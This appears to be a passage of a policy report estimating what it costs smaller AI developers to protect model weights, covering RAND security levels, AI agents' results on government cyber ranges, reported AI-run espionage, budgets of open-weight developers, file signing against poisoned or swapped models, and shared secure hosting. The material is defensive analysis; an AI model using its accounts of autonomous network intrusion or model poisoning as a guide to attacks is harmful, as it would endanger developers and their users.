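The study's experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or cost-effective. Only one of the study's 20 experts was listed as a specialist in AI research, so it is better evidence of how methods leak than of how much security rules would slow researchers down.

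Dividing work into separate projects also suits large laboratories better. In a team of ten researchers, several people may need to understand the entire training process, and any of them can take that knowledge to a new employer. Confidentiality agreements may discourage them from sharing it, but they will still have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer can choose a lower security level for its methods than for its weights. For a startup trying to reach SL3, level 2 for methods is probably a sensible compromise. A laboratory that publishes its methods can skip most of these measures and spend the money on checking its data and code.

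## Is AI making protection cheaper or dearer?

RAND's attacker tiers are based on the assumption that skilled people are scarce and expensive. The ten professionals behind an OC3 operation would cost about $608,000 for three months at the Department of Defense's rate for a senior specialist. If an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) can do much of their work, a group with far less money can attempt a similar operation. A developer's existing SL2 defences would then stop fewer attackers.

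AI can also make each defence cheaper, for example by reviewing code. A given set of security measures may therefore cost less, but a developer may need more of them to keep out the same attackers.

### How well models attack in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

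That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The new network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it contains no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models still solved it, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the costs.

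| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for 59 runs at the newest model's median cost. An hour of the model's work costs about $11, compared with $117 for a senior specialist's. If the two hours were equivalent, which they aren't, the labour in the OC3 operation would cost about $57,000 instead of $608,000. That is still beyond an OC2 budget, but many more groups could raise it.

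Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains why a real break-in would be harder. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit the public version's help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials.

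A developer at SL3 has to assume that the attacker is already inside, so the setup error matters less at that level. The lack of security staff matters more, because staff account for much of the cost of SL3. A company network that follows standard practice is probably closer to SL2 than to SL3, so the result is mainly a warning about SL2.

AI cyber capability has advanced fast enough to make a security plan outdated within a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time an expert would need, for the best models to complete it 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The tests can no longer measure the best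 models well, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

A richer attacker still has an advantage when everyone uses the same model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance kept rising with the computing budget, without levelling off. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

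Attackers can avoid the safeguards on commercial models by downloading an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A long run on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models were less capable: GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11, and DeepSeek's model did worse.

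If the same gap holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

### What attackers have done with AI

States appear to have started using AI agents before most criminals did. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI conducted almost entirely. In August 2026, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cyber services and benefits when clients take the threat seriously, but both cases come from earlier reports.

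Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers are using software designed for legitimate security testing, running it with cheap open models or with models they access through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

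So far, AI tools have made familiar attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The NCSC found that the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness, and that good basic security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The tools also generate a lot of network activity, so defenders can detect them easily, although later tools may be harder to detect.

The rise may also be too recent to show a trend. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC announced the marked rise three weeks later.

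Cathedral's test of Anthropic in October fits the NCSC's account. Its agents needed under 12 hours, but they got in through ordinary third-party software, not Anthropic's own. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic says it cut off the access the same day, disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. A startup with one security specialist would struggle to respond that quickly, especially at a weekend.

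Insiders may gain more from AI than other attackers do. Many already have a valid password but lack the skill to get past the controls around the weights. A capable AI agent could supply that skill for a few hundred dollars.

AI helps much less with bribing a colleague or carrying a drive out of a building than with exploiting software flaws. Some cheap measures are therefore more valuable than before, because they don't depend on software being free of flaws. For example, an AI agent can't copy a checkpoint that the developer has deleted or touch a hardware key on someone's desk.

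### What AI does for the defender

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* identifies three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them automatically.

Hardening has become much cheaper. A 50-person developer would spend about $2.3 million to read four million lines of outside code by hand. At ten tokens per line, a model would read 40 million tokens, which would cost $34 at the rate AISI paid for Opus 4.6. That rate includes a discount for text that agents reread, so new code might cost ten times as much. A careful review might also take ten passes, which would bring the total to $3,400.

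Most of the expense would then be in checking the results. If the model raised 1,000 warnings and a senior specialist spent half an hour on each, checking them would cost $58,000. These quantities are assumptions, but the total could be several times higher and still be far below $2.3 million. The review could miss a well-hidden flaw, particularly since a state can run the same models on its own malicious code and keep changing the code until the models find nothing.

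Developers can also use AI to attack their own systems. Running GPT-6.2 Astra once a week, at its median cost on Zero Energy, would cost about $8,700 a year, while one outside tester working for three weeks would cost $31,200. The tester is still useful for attacks that a model can't try, such as talking an employee into opening a door.

AI may also make it affordable to rewrite old software in a safer language such as Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors behind many security flaws. Suppose five staff specialists would need 18 months to rewrite an 800,000-line program by hand. At the Department of Defense's rates, they would cost $1.5 million. If one specialist could do the same work in four months with an AI agent that cost 15 cents a line, the total would be about $188,000, including $120,000 for the agent. All the inputs to this comparison except the wages are assumptions.

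A small AI developer has less to gain from this than the example suggests. Most of its own code is probably in Python, which already prevents most memory errors, and the LiteLLM attackers got in with stolen credentials. The riskier code is in operating systems, drivers and libraries that other organisations maintain. A startup that rewrote such a library would then have to maintain its own version.

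Small developers do benefit when those organisations use AI to fix their own products. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn, and anyone who runs Linux gets the fixes free. The UK government's Project DROMOS used AI on its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

However, someone has to install all these updates quickly. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), while RAND's SL3 list allows up to seven days for production systems. The $250,000 budget for a small developer includes $101,400 for routine upkeep. If twice as many updates took twice as much work, upkeep would take the specialist's whole year. Faster patching also conflicts with the three-day waiting period that protects against hijacked packages, so someone has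 to decide which updates are urgent enough to skip it.

Responding to attacks is harder to automate. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or fails, while a defending agent often gets none. A defending agent also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, and Chismon concludes that organisations can't yet rely on defensive agents.

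Chismon's argument is weaker for actions that are limited and easy to reverse. If an agent wrongly blocks outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights, the service stops until someone lifts the block. A startup might well accept that risk overnight, though a hospital network might not.

### Who gets the best tools first

Attackers can usually adopt a new tool as soon as it works. Nevo argues, in a piece published by IFP, that defenders are slower because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they change important systems. This applies mainly to large organisations. A 50-person company with one rented cluster could start using an AI code reviewer the same day, if someone has time to set it up and read its findings. *AI Security Priorities* lists cost and limited organisational capacity among the reasons available fixes go unused, and both explain a small company's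 delays better than slow approvals do.

Access to the strongest defensive models is a bigger obstacle than their price. Only approved users of Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, can use the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security tasks. A startup without approval has to use the public version, which may refuse to attack even the startup's own network. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar restriction on an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

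Daybreak accepts applications, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. A startup guarding its own weights does not obviously qualify, although one that supplies hospitals might. The UK's planned Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents, is meant to work inside organisations across the country, but its £60 million first phase covers only detecting and blocking attacks.

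A developer that doesn't qualify can still test its own security with open-weight models, which require no approval and can run on its own machines, so its code never leaves them. These tests show roughly what criminals using open models could do, but they miss what a state with access to a stronger model could find.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage in the long run, because they control the system and can monitor and change it, but it says they will have to invest to benefit from that advantage. In the short run, a small developer will probably pay more to keep out the same people. If AI made OC2 attackers as capable as OC3 attackers, the developer would need SL3, at $2.8 million a year or more, instead of SL2, at no more than $1 million. AI would have to cut the cost of SL3 by almost two-thirds to make up the difference. AI has probably not raised attackers by a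 full tier yet, since most recorded attacks still rely on basic mistakes.

### Signs that the balance has tipped

AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from starting points outside and inside the network. If a model got in from outside for less than $10,000 while a live security team tried to stop it, SL2 would no longer stop the attackers it is meant for. If an open-weight model solved the current version, no company could withdraw that ability or ban the people misusing it.

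Outside the tests, the clearest evidence that AI favours attackers would be a theft of weights by a small group with no insider and no state behind it. It would also matter if the NCSC found that criminals had begun to rely on previously unknown flaws instead of ones that already have a patch.

The number of flaws defenders fix is harder to interpret. A thousand repairs in a month could mean Linux is becoming safer or that it contained far more flaws than anyone thought. If defenders found fewer serious flaws each month even as the models they search with improved, they would probably be running out of flaws to find. AISI could test this more directly by having one model repair Zero Energy before an equally capable one attacks it.

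A small developer can also track whether its defences are keeping up by hiring a tester every year, having the tester use the newest models, and recording how long the tester takes to reach the weights.

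## How much do smaller developers have to spend?

Smaller developers' budgets vary far more than the estimates of what security would cost them. SL3 would cost a 50-person developer between $2.8 million and $8.8 million a year, a threefold range, while a well-funded startup may have a hundred times the budget of a university group. Funding announcements are also a poor guide to what a developer can spend in a year, because investors' money has to last until the next round and grants are usually restricted to a particular purpose.

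### What startups raise and spend

Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup that publishes its models' weights, had $30 million in the bank in 2025 when it decided to build models from scratch (Garfinkle, 2026, *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*). It spent about $20 million on four models. The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights.

*Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the $20 million covers salaries, computing, data, infrastructure and operations. That makes it close to a full year's budget. VentureBeat instead attributes the whole sum to one 33-day training run on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would come to about $12 per chip per hour. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a price of $2 an hour for the older H100. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the newer chip alone, so Arcee's own account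 of broader spending is more plausible.

On a $20 million budget, SL2 would have taken 3 to 5 percent of Arcee's spending and SL3 between 14 and 44 percent. Even at the low estimate, SL3 would cost $4.7 million in the first year, nearly half of the $10 million Arcee had left after training.

Arcee also had few employees. In June 2026 it reported 30, 14 of them in research, according to AI Engineer's *Local Models*. Hiring five security specialists would have increased its staff by a sixth, and hiring RAND's minimum of two dozen would have nearly doubled it.

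Arcee's finances changed in September 2026, when it raised money at a valuation of $1 billion, not counting the new investment. Arcee didn't disclose how much it raised, but a source told Garfinkle that it was at least $150 million. If $150 million lasts three years, Arcee can spend $50 million a year, and SL3 would cost 6 to 18 percent of that. But Arcee raised the money for new models and products, and it would have to build fewer of them to pay for SL3.

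Prime Intellect, whose team co-wrote the technical report listed on Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview* page, is similarly well funded. It raised $130 million in a round that brought its total to more than $150 million, according to the announcement carried by Intel Capital, one of the investors. Startups at this stage can probably afford some version of SL3, but many others never raise a tenth as much.

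### Non-profit and public developers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit behind the OLMo models, is richer than most startups. Its 2024 tax filing shows revenue of $206 million and expenses of $145 million, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. GeekWire reported that it had roughly 200 staff when its chief executive resigned in 2026. SL3 would cost the equivalent of 2 to 6 percent of Ai2's 2024 expenses using the Pentagon's engineering figure for a small entity, or 9 to 13 percent using the figure for a larger one.

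But Ai2 can't freely move its money between projects. Its largest recent award is $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, for open models for science. NSF, the US government's science funding agency, is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. If security for the project's models had to come out of the award, SL3 would take 9 to 29 percent of it. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). That money is for turning a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change, so Ai2 would have trouble using it to pay for an OLMo security team.

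The institute's main funder has also moved towards applied uses of AI and now asks Ai2 to submit proposals. According to GeekWire, these changes contributed to several top researchers leaving. Ai2 could include security in its proposals as an overhead, like rent and accounting, but a funder comparing two proposals may still prefer the one that spends more on research.

Training a model can cost less than protecting it. Ai2 needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to take the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 from the start of training to its final evaluation. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, slightly less than the low estimate for one year of SL3.

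The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort is exploratory work. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. Exploratory runs also produce checkpoints, so a developer that guards only those from the final run would leave most of them unprotected.

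The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built the open model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. More than 100 scientists took part, and training ran for several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. The electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs.

According to EPFL's *Apertus* page, the project's main funding was over 10 million chip-hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, for Apertus and more specialised models. The board that oversees the two universities also contributed. At $2 an hour, 10 million chip-hours would be worth $20 million, as much as Arcee spent on everything, though the comparison is rough because the chips are of a different type. More importantly, Arcee could have bought less computing and hired a security specialist with the savings, but a university can't use chip-hours to pay salaries.

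### A university group

Most university groups have much less to spend than the Apertus team. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has more than 800 researchers and over 20 million chip-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. An equal split would give each researcher about 25,000 hours, enough to keep nearly three chips running all year. A group of ten would get 250,000 hours, worth $500,000 at the H100 price.

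Real allocations are uneven because a few large projects use much of the machine, and many universities elsewhere have no supercomputer like Alps. The calculation is still a reasonable guide to how much computing time a fortunate group gets. If such a group also had $1.5 million a year in grants for salaries, equipment and overheads, its total budget would be $2 million, a quarter of it in computing time.

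The $250,000 list of protections would take an eighth of that budget, or a sixth of the cash. Doing only the first three items (deleting stray copies, issuing hardware keys and cutting access to the weights) would cost about $28,000 for ten people, nearly all of it working time. The group would probably give the job to a doctoral student, which would save cash but delay the student's research by about seven weeks.

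### What share of a budget goes on security

A common rule of thumb is that a company should spend about a tenth of its technology budget on security. For a manufacturer or a shop, technology is a small part of total spending, so security may come to less than 1 percent of the total. An AI developer spends most of its money on chips and technical staff, so the same rule gives it a generous security budget of nearly a tenth of its total spending.

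Large laboratories have said more about staff than about money. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. RAND's rule for SL3 is also 5 percent, with a minimum of two dozen people. At a 50-person developer, Anthropic's range would mean three to five people, which supports the team of five in the low estimate for SL3. But Anthropic has far more employees, and 5 percent of a large workforce can include specialists in more subjects than three people can cover.

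The share of staff and the share of spending can also differ widely at an AI developer. If Arcee's 30 employees each cost $203,000 a year, the Department of Defense's figure for a staff IT specialist, payroll would be about $6 million of the company's $20 million in total spending. The low estimate for SL3 would equal 14 percent of total spending but 46 percent of payroll.

### The costs against three budgets

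The next table compares the annual costs with budgets of $2 million, $30 million and $300 million. These are roughly the budgets of a well-funded university group, a startup that trains its own models, and a company almost too large to count as a smaller developer. The last column gives the budget at which each level would cost exactly a tenth of it.

| Protection | Cost per year | Share of $2 million | Share of $30 million | Share of $300 million | Takes a tenth at |
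|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $0.1–0.23 million | 5–12% | Under 1% | Under 1% | $1–2.3 million |
| The $250,000 list | $0.25 million | 13% | 1% | Under 1% | $2.5 million |
| SL2 | $0.6–1 million | 30–50% | 2–3% | 1% or less | $6–10 million |
| CMMC Level 3, small entity | $1.43 million | 72% | 5% | – | $14 million |
| CMMC Level 3, larger entity | $11.2 million | – | 37% | 4% | $112 million |
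| SL3 | $2.8–8.8 million | 140–440% | 9–29% | 4–6% | $28–88 million |
| SL4 | $6.9–21.8 million | 345–1,090% | 23–73% | 6–11% | $69–218 million |

In the $300 million column, the shares for SL3 and SL4 are based on the Pentagon's costs for a larger entity. This raises the cost of SL3 to between $13 million and $19 million a year and SL4 to between $17 million and $32 million. But both take a smaller share of the budget than they do at $30 million, because the costs grow by less than the tenfold increase in budget. SL5 is missing because nobody can price it yet.

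A developer with $2 million a year can afford SL1 and perhaps the list, but SL3 would cost more than its entire budget. A developer with $30 million can easily afford SL2, and whether it can afford SL3 depends on which cost estimate is right. A developer with $300 million that lacks SL3 has probably chosen to spend the money on something else.

The thresholds in the last column move a great deal with the assumptions:

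- **The acceptable share.** A developer willing to spend only 5 percent on security would need a budget of $56 million to $176 million for SL3. One willing to spend 20 percent would need $14 million to $44 million.
- **The size of the team.** Each additional senior specialist costs $243,000 a year and so raises the threshold by $2.4 million. Replacing the five staff specialists in the low estimate with RAND's two dozen senior ones raises it by $48 million.
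- **The complexity of the network.** With the larger-entity figures, SL3 takes a tenth at $131 million to $190 million.
- **The first year.** The low estimate for SL3 costs $4.7 million in its first year, which is a tenth of $47 million.

The thresholds for SL2 are less sensitive because it needs fewer specialists and no special engineering. A developer with a budget of more than $10 million a year can almost certainly afford it. For SL3, a developer with less than $14 million a year would have to spend over a fifth of its budget even at the low estimate. A developer with more than $190 million a year would spend less than a tenth even at the high estimate for a larger entity. Most venture-funded model developers probably have budgets between those two figures, and whether they can afford SL3 depends on how much they have to protect.

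### What an open-weight developer still has to protect

Arcee, Ai2 and the Swiss universities publish their weights, so the costs of SL3 and SL4 don't apply to most of their finished models. They still have to keep their unreleased models and customers' data secret, and make sure nobody alters what they publish.

A developer that publishes its models needs to keep the weights secret only until release. For Olmo 3 that meant about two months of training, plus the time to prepare the release. Ai2 then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. A thief during those three weeks would have gained an improvement to an already public model a few weeks early. Arcee leaves even less to steal, because it also publishes versions from before the later stages of training, which Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* calls "true base models".

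The exception is a model that the developer decides is too dangerous to publish. RAND recommends basing that decision on whether the risks justify controlling access. But a developer that planned to publish the weights may have only basic security when it discovers the danger in testing, and SL3 takes months to build. The developer could delete the weights, which costs nothing beyond the money already spent on training. It could also move them to an encrypted drive in a safe, where attackers on the network at least can't reach them. An open-weight developer should choose between these options before it trains a model that might be dangerous, because otherwise the weights will stay on ordinary servers while it decides.

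Many open-weight developers earn money by adapting their models to a customer's documents or by running models for customers. Arcee began by adapting existing models, and it plans to work extensively with companies owned by Vista Equity Partners, one of its investors. A model retrained on private documents can repeat parts of them, so its weights need about the same protection as the documents, even if the original model is public.

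The cheapest solution is to retrain the model on the customer's own machines and keep no copy. Open weights make that easy, because the customer can download the model and run it without sending data anywhere. A developer that runs the model itself has to receive users' requests, which can contain source code, contracts or medical details. Trinity-Large-Preview handled 3.37 trillion tokens in two months through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. If the developer deletes each request as soon as it has answered, attackers who break in can steal much less data.

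By June 2026, Arcee had more than 200 models on Hugging Face, with millions of downloads. An attacker who replaced the file for one of these models could reach every organisation that downloaded it afterwards. In some older formats, a model file can contain a program that runs when the user loads the file.

Users can detect a changed file with a checksum, the same kind of fingerprint that protects training data and checkpoints. A checksum made with SHA-256, a common method, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The developer publishes the checksum, and the user recalculates it after downloading. If the two checksums differ, the user has the wrong file or a damaged one.

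An attacker who controls the download page can replace the checksum along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys:

1. The developer creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone.
2. It calculates a checksum for each of the model's files and puts them in a list.
3. It signs the list with the private key.
4. The user checks the signature with the public key, then compares each downloaded file with the list.

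Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a signature that passes the check in the last step. The user needs a reliable copy of the public key, so the developer should publish it in more than one place. Doing so is especially important for Arcee, because a partnership makes Hugging Face the exclusive host of its models.

The private key is now the developer's most valuable secret. It should be kept on a hardware device that signs files without revealing the key, and a second person should approve each signature. A thief could use the key to sign anything in the developer's name until users learned to reject it. Losing the key is less serious because the developer can announce a new one, but users then have to decide whether the announcement is genuine.

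Signatures have other limits. If a developer's training data has been secretly poisoned, the developer will sign a poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. Many people also download compressed versions made by volunteers, and the original signature doesn't match these because their weights are different. And a signature protects only the users who check it, which most won't do unless their software does it automatically.

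Signing is still one of the best purchases an open-weight developer can make. It can be done with free software, and two weeks of a specialist's time plus two hardware devices would cost about $7,900. The pipeline controls against criminals add $111,300, hardware keys for staff $8,900, and a year of updates, logs and alerts $101,400. The total is about $230,000, or just over 1 percent of what Arcee spent on its models. This excludes the cost of protecting customers' data, which depends on how much the developer keeps.

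### What a university has to protect

A university is open by design. Students and visitors connect their own computers to its network, work from home and leave after a term or a few years. Several of RAND's SL3 measures conflict with this openness, including background checks for every employee, a rule that only approved devices may be used and a ban on sharing machines with other organisations.

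Shared clusters are the hardest of these to change. More than ten academic institutions support the Swiss AI Initiative, and its researchers train on the same supercomputer. Sharing makes the machine affordable, but each user depends on the administrators and on the software that keeps users' files separate. A flaw that gave an ordinary user administrator access would expose everyone's work. A single research group can't fix such a flaw or install an egress limit on the cluster.

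Large collaborations also involve many accounts. At the same invented risk of 1 percent per person per year, 100 people with access would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure a year. Not every scientist on a project needs access to the weights, so giving it to everyone by default maximizes this risk for no benefit.

A group can reduce that risk without the university changing anything. It can encrypt its unreleased checkpoints and give the key to two permanent members of staff. It can also close accounts on the day people leave and check who can read its folders on the cluster, since shared folders often give access to more people than their owners realise. These measures take a few hours a month and would stop a former student or a curious colleague, but not an attacker who controlled the cluster.

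Governments also impose research-security rules. In the United States, a 2021 presidential memorandum calls on institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. Such a programme gives a research group staff it can ask for help and some network protection. But it covers the whole university and does little to identify where a group keeps its checkpoints.

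The US inspector general's 2022 review of research contractors showed that research organisations have had difficulty following more demanding rules. Universities can also rarely exclude people by nationality without losing many of their best researchers. A group that wants to train a model worth stealing would probably do better to rent separate machines than to bring a campus up to SL3.

Most smaller groups don't need to spend money protecting model weights against serious attackers. A group that studies published models, or publishes its own within weeks, has few secrets to lose. Its main concerns are the integrity of its results, the privacy of any personal data and the theft of computing time. Criminals can use a cluster or sell access to it regardless of the quality of the models on it.

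### Which developers a state has reason to target

A state has little reason to steal the published weights of OLMo, Apertus or Trinity, because it can download them. If a startup's model is only a light adaptation of a free one, a thief gains only the startup's changes, which may matter to a competitor but rarely to an intelligence service.

Building a similar model may also be cheaper than stealing one. An OC4 operation can cost up to $10 million, while the final training run of Olmo 3's largest version cost about $2.75 million at market prices. The comparison is rough, since many thefts cost far less than $10 million and training also takes chips, time and experienced people. Still, a state has better targets for theft than a general-purpose model its own companies could match.

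A small developer becomes a more attractive target when it has an unpublished model that is better than any open model at something like finding software flaws or designing proteins. A general cyber model may not keep this advantage for long, since AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A specialised model trained on private laboratory data could stay ahead for longer, because a rival would need the data as well as the chips. Small developers with such models have the clearest reason to pay for SL4.

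Other developers attract attackers because of whom they work with. Arcee is a partner in the open-model work of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that connects 17 national laboratories. A foreign state would gain nothing by copying Arcee's published weights, but it could gain a great deal by altering a model before those laboratories install it. The serious state threat to Arcee is therefore sabotage, so it should pay to protect its signing keys, build systems and training data before it pays for egress limits.

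EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* presents the Apertus model as part of a sovereign AI infrastructure that public institutions can adapt to their needs. If Swiss ministries came to depend on it, a foreign intelligence service would have a reason to tamper with it. Because the model is fully open, outsiders can inspect its training data and code for signs of poisoning, but attackers can also see exactly which sources it was trained on.

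Suppliers can be targets even if their own models are weak. Mercor trained none of the leading models, yet a break-in there may have exposed the training methods of several companies that did. A startup that labels data, tests unreleased models or runs training for other developers should judge its risk by that of its most important customer. That customer is usually richer, and can reasonably require better security in the contract and pay part of the cost.

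If a company retrains an open model on hospital records, a state or a criminal gang may well want the records, and want the weights only for what they reveal about those records. The company should start with the protection that medical data needs anyway, then treat the retrained weights as another copy of the records.

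## Can smaller developers share secure infrastructure?

Much of what a 50-person developer would buy for SL3 could also protect other developers' models. A red team needs about as long to test an interface whether one company uses it or ten, and a guard can watch a building however many models it holds. A host could therefore build one secure site, rent space to several developers and split these costs among them.

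Suppose a host spends $50 million on securing a new site, including shielding, isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data. Tenants pay separately for chips and electricity, which they would need anywhere. If the security work remains useful for five years, it costs $10 million a year. Each year, RAND's minimum of 24 security specialists adds $5.8 million, a test by an elite red team adds $1.35 million, and four guard posts add $1.05 million. The total is $18.2 million a year, however many tenants there are. Each tenant also needs some work of its own, assumed here to require three specialists, two at the developer and one at the host.

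| Cost per tenant per year | 5 tenants | 20 tenants | 50 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site, its staff and its testing | $3.65 million | $0.91 million | $0.36 million |
| Work for that tenant alone | $0.61 million | $0.61 million | $0.61 million |
| **Total** | **$4.26 million** | **$1.52 million** | **$0.97 million** |
| Share of a $30 million budget | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The site's price, its lifetime and the number of specialists (three) are assumptions, and the wage figures come from the Department of Defense. On these figures, sharing becomes cheaper than reaching SL3 alone once the site has nine tenants if working alone costs $2.8 million (the low estimate), or three tenants if it costs $8.8 million (the high estimate).

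Most of the savings from sharing a site come with the first 20 tenants. Expanding from five tenants to 20 saves each tenant $2.7 million a year. Expanding from 20 to 50 saves each only another $0.5 million, and it brings 30 more companies' staff and code onto the site. If the host set its prices assuming 20 tenants and only five signed up, it would lose $13.7 million a year.

### Ordinary cloud

Cloud companies already share security in this way, but only partly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in its *Shared Responsibility Model* how it divides the work with a customer who rents a machine.

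| Task | Host | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and hardware | All of it | Nothing |
| Software that divides a machine among customers | All of it | Nothing |
| Operating system and programs on the rented machine | Nothing | Updates and settings |
| Firewall | Provides it | Sets the rules |
| Data | Provides encryption tools | Decides what to encrypt and who may open it |
| Staff | Trains its own | Trains its own |

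Nearly everything on the $250,000 list of protections remains the developer's responsibility. AWS won't delete a startup's forgotten checkpoints or notice that too many of the startup's researchers can open the weights. Even perfect physical security would not have stopped the malicious versions of LiteLLM from running.

A tenant can hand over more responsibility by renting a managed service. Under NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for AI clouds, the operator of such a service also runs the system that assigns jobs to machines, and the tenant manages only its own applications. This saves a small team a lot of routine work, but it gives the operator control over more of the software near the weights.

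RAND gives Amazon's GovCloud as an example of a suitable cloud network for SL3. GovCloud consists of separate regions administered only by AWS employees who are US citizens. It meets FedRAMP High and is also open to non-government work. Until recently it was poorly suited to training models, but in May AWS added machines with eight Nvidia B200 chips each (AWS, 2026).

Renting such a machine in GovCloud costs only about 4 percent more than in ordinary US regions. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists it at $102.96 an hour in GovCloud and $98.84 in ordinary regions. The difference adds about $42,000 to every $1 million spent on chips, less than half the $100,000 implied by the 10 percent assumed earlier for SL3.

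Paying more for AWS GovCloud may not buy much extra protection. AWS describes GovCloud as having "the same high level of security" as its other regions. The extra money mainly buys vetted administrators, separation from other regions and easier compliance with government rules. The first two help against insiders at the host, but not against an attacker who steals a password from the startup.

### Specialised AI clouds

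Many developers rent from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in AI chips. They aren't necessarily cheaper. CoreWeave, one of the best known, lists eight B200s at $115.04 an hour on demand, 16 percent more than AWS charges in its ordinary regions. The two prices aren't quite comparable, because the AWS price is for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. CoreWeave also sells spare capacity at $40.08 an hour.

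CoreWeave's *Compliance Programs* lists four standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages information security. CoreWeave also restricts infrastructure access to authorised staff who need it, and requires the companies whose buildings it uses to follow the same two standards. These commitments are reasonable, but they don't correspond to any of RAND's levels. FAI found that the most widely used security standards were never meant for AI training, so a certificate is weak evidence that weights are safe.

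*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes four months of testing for the research firm SemiAnalysis of 32 clusters at 25 cloud providers. At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. At one, they used two accounts of their own to show that a customer could run code inside another customer's account.

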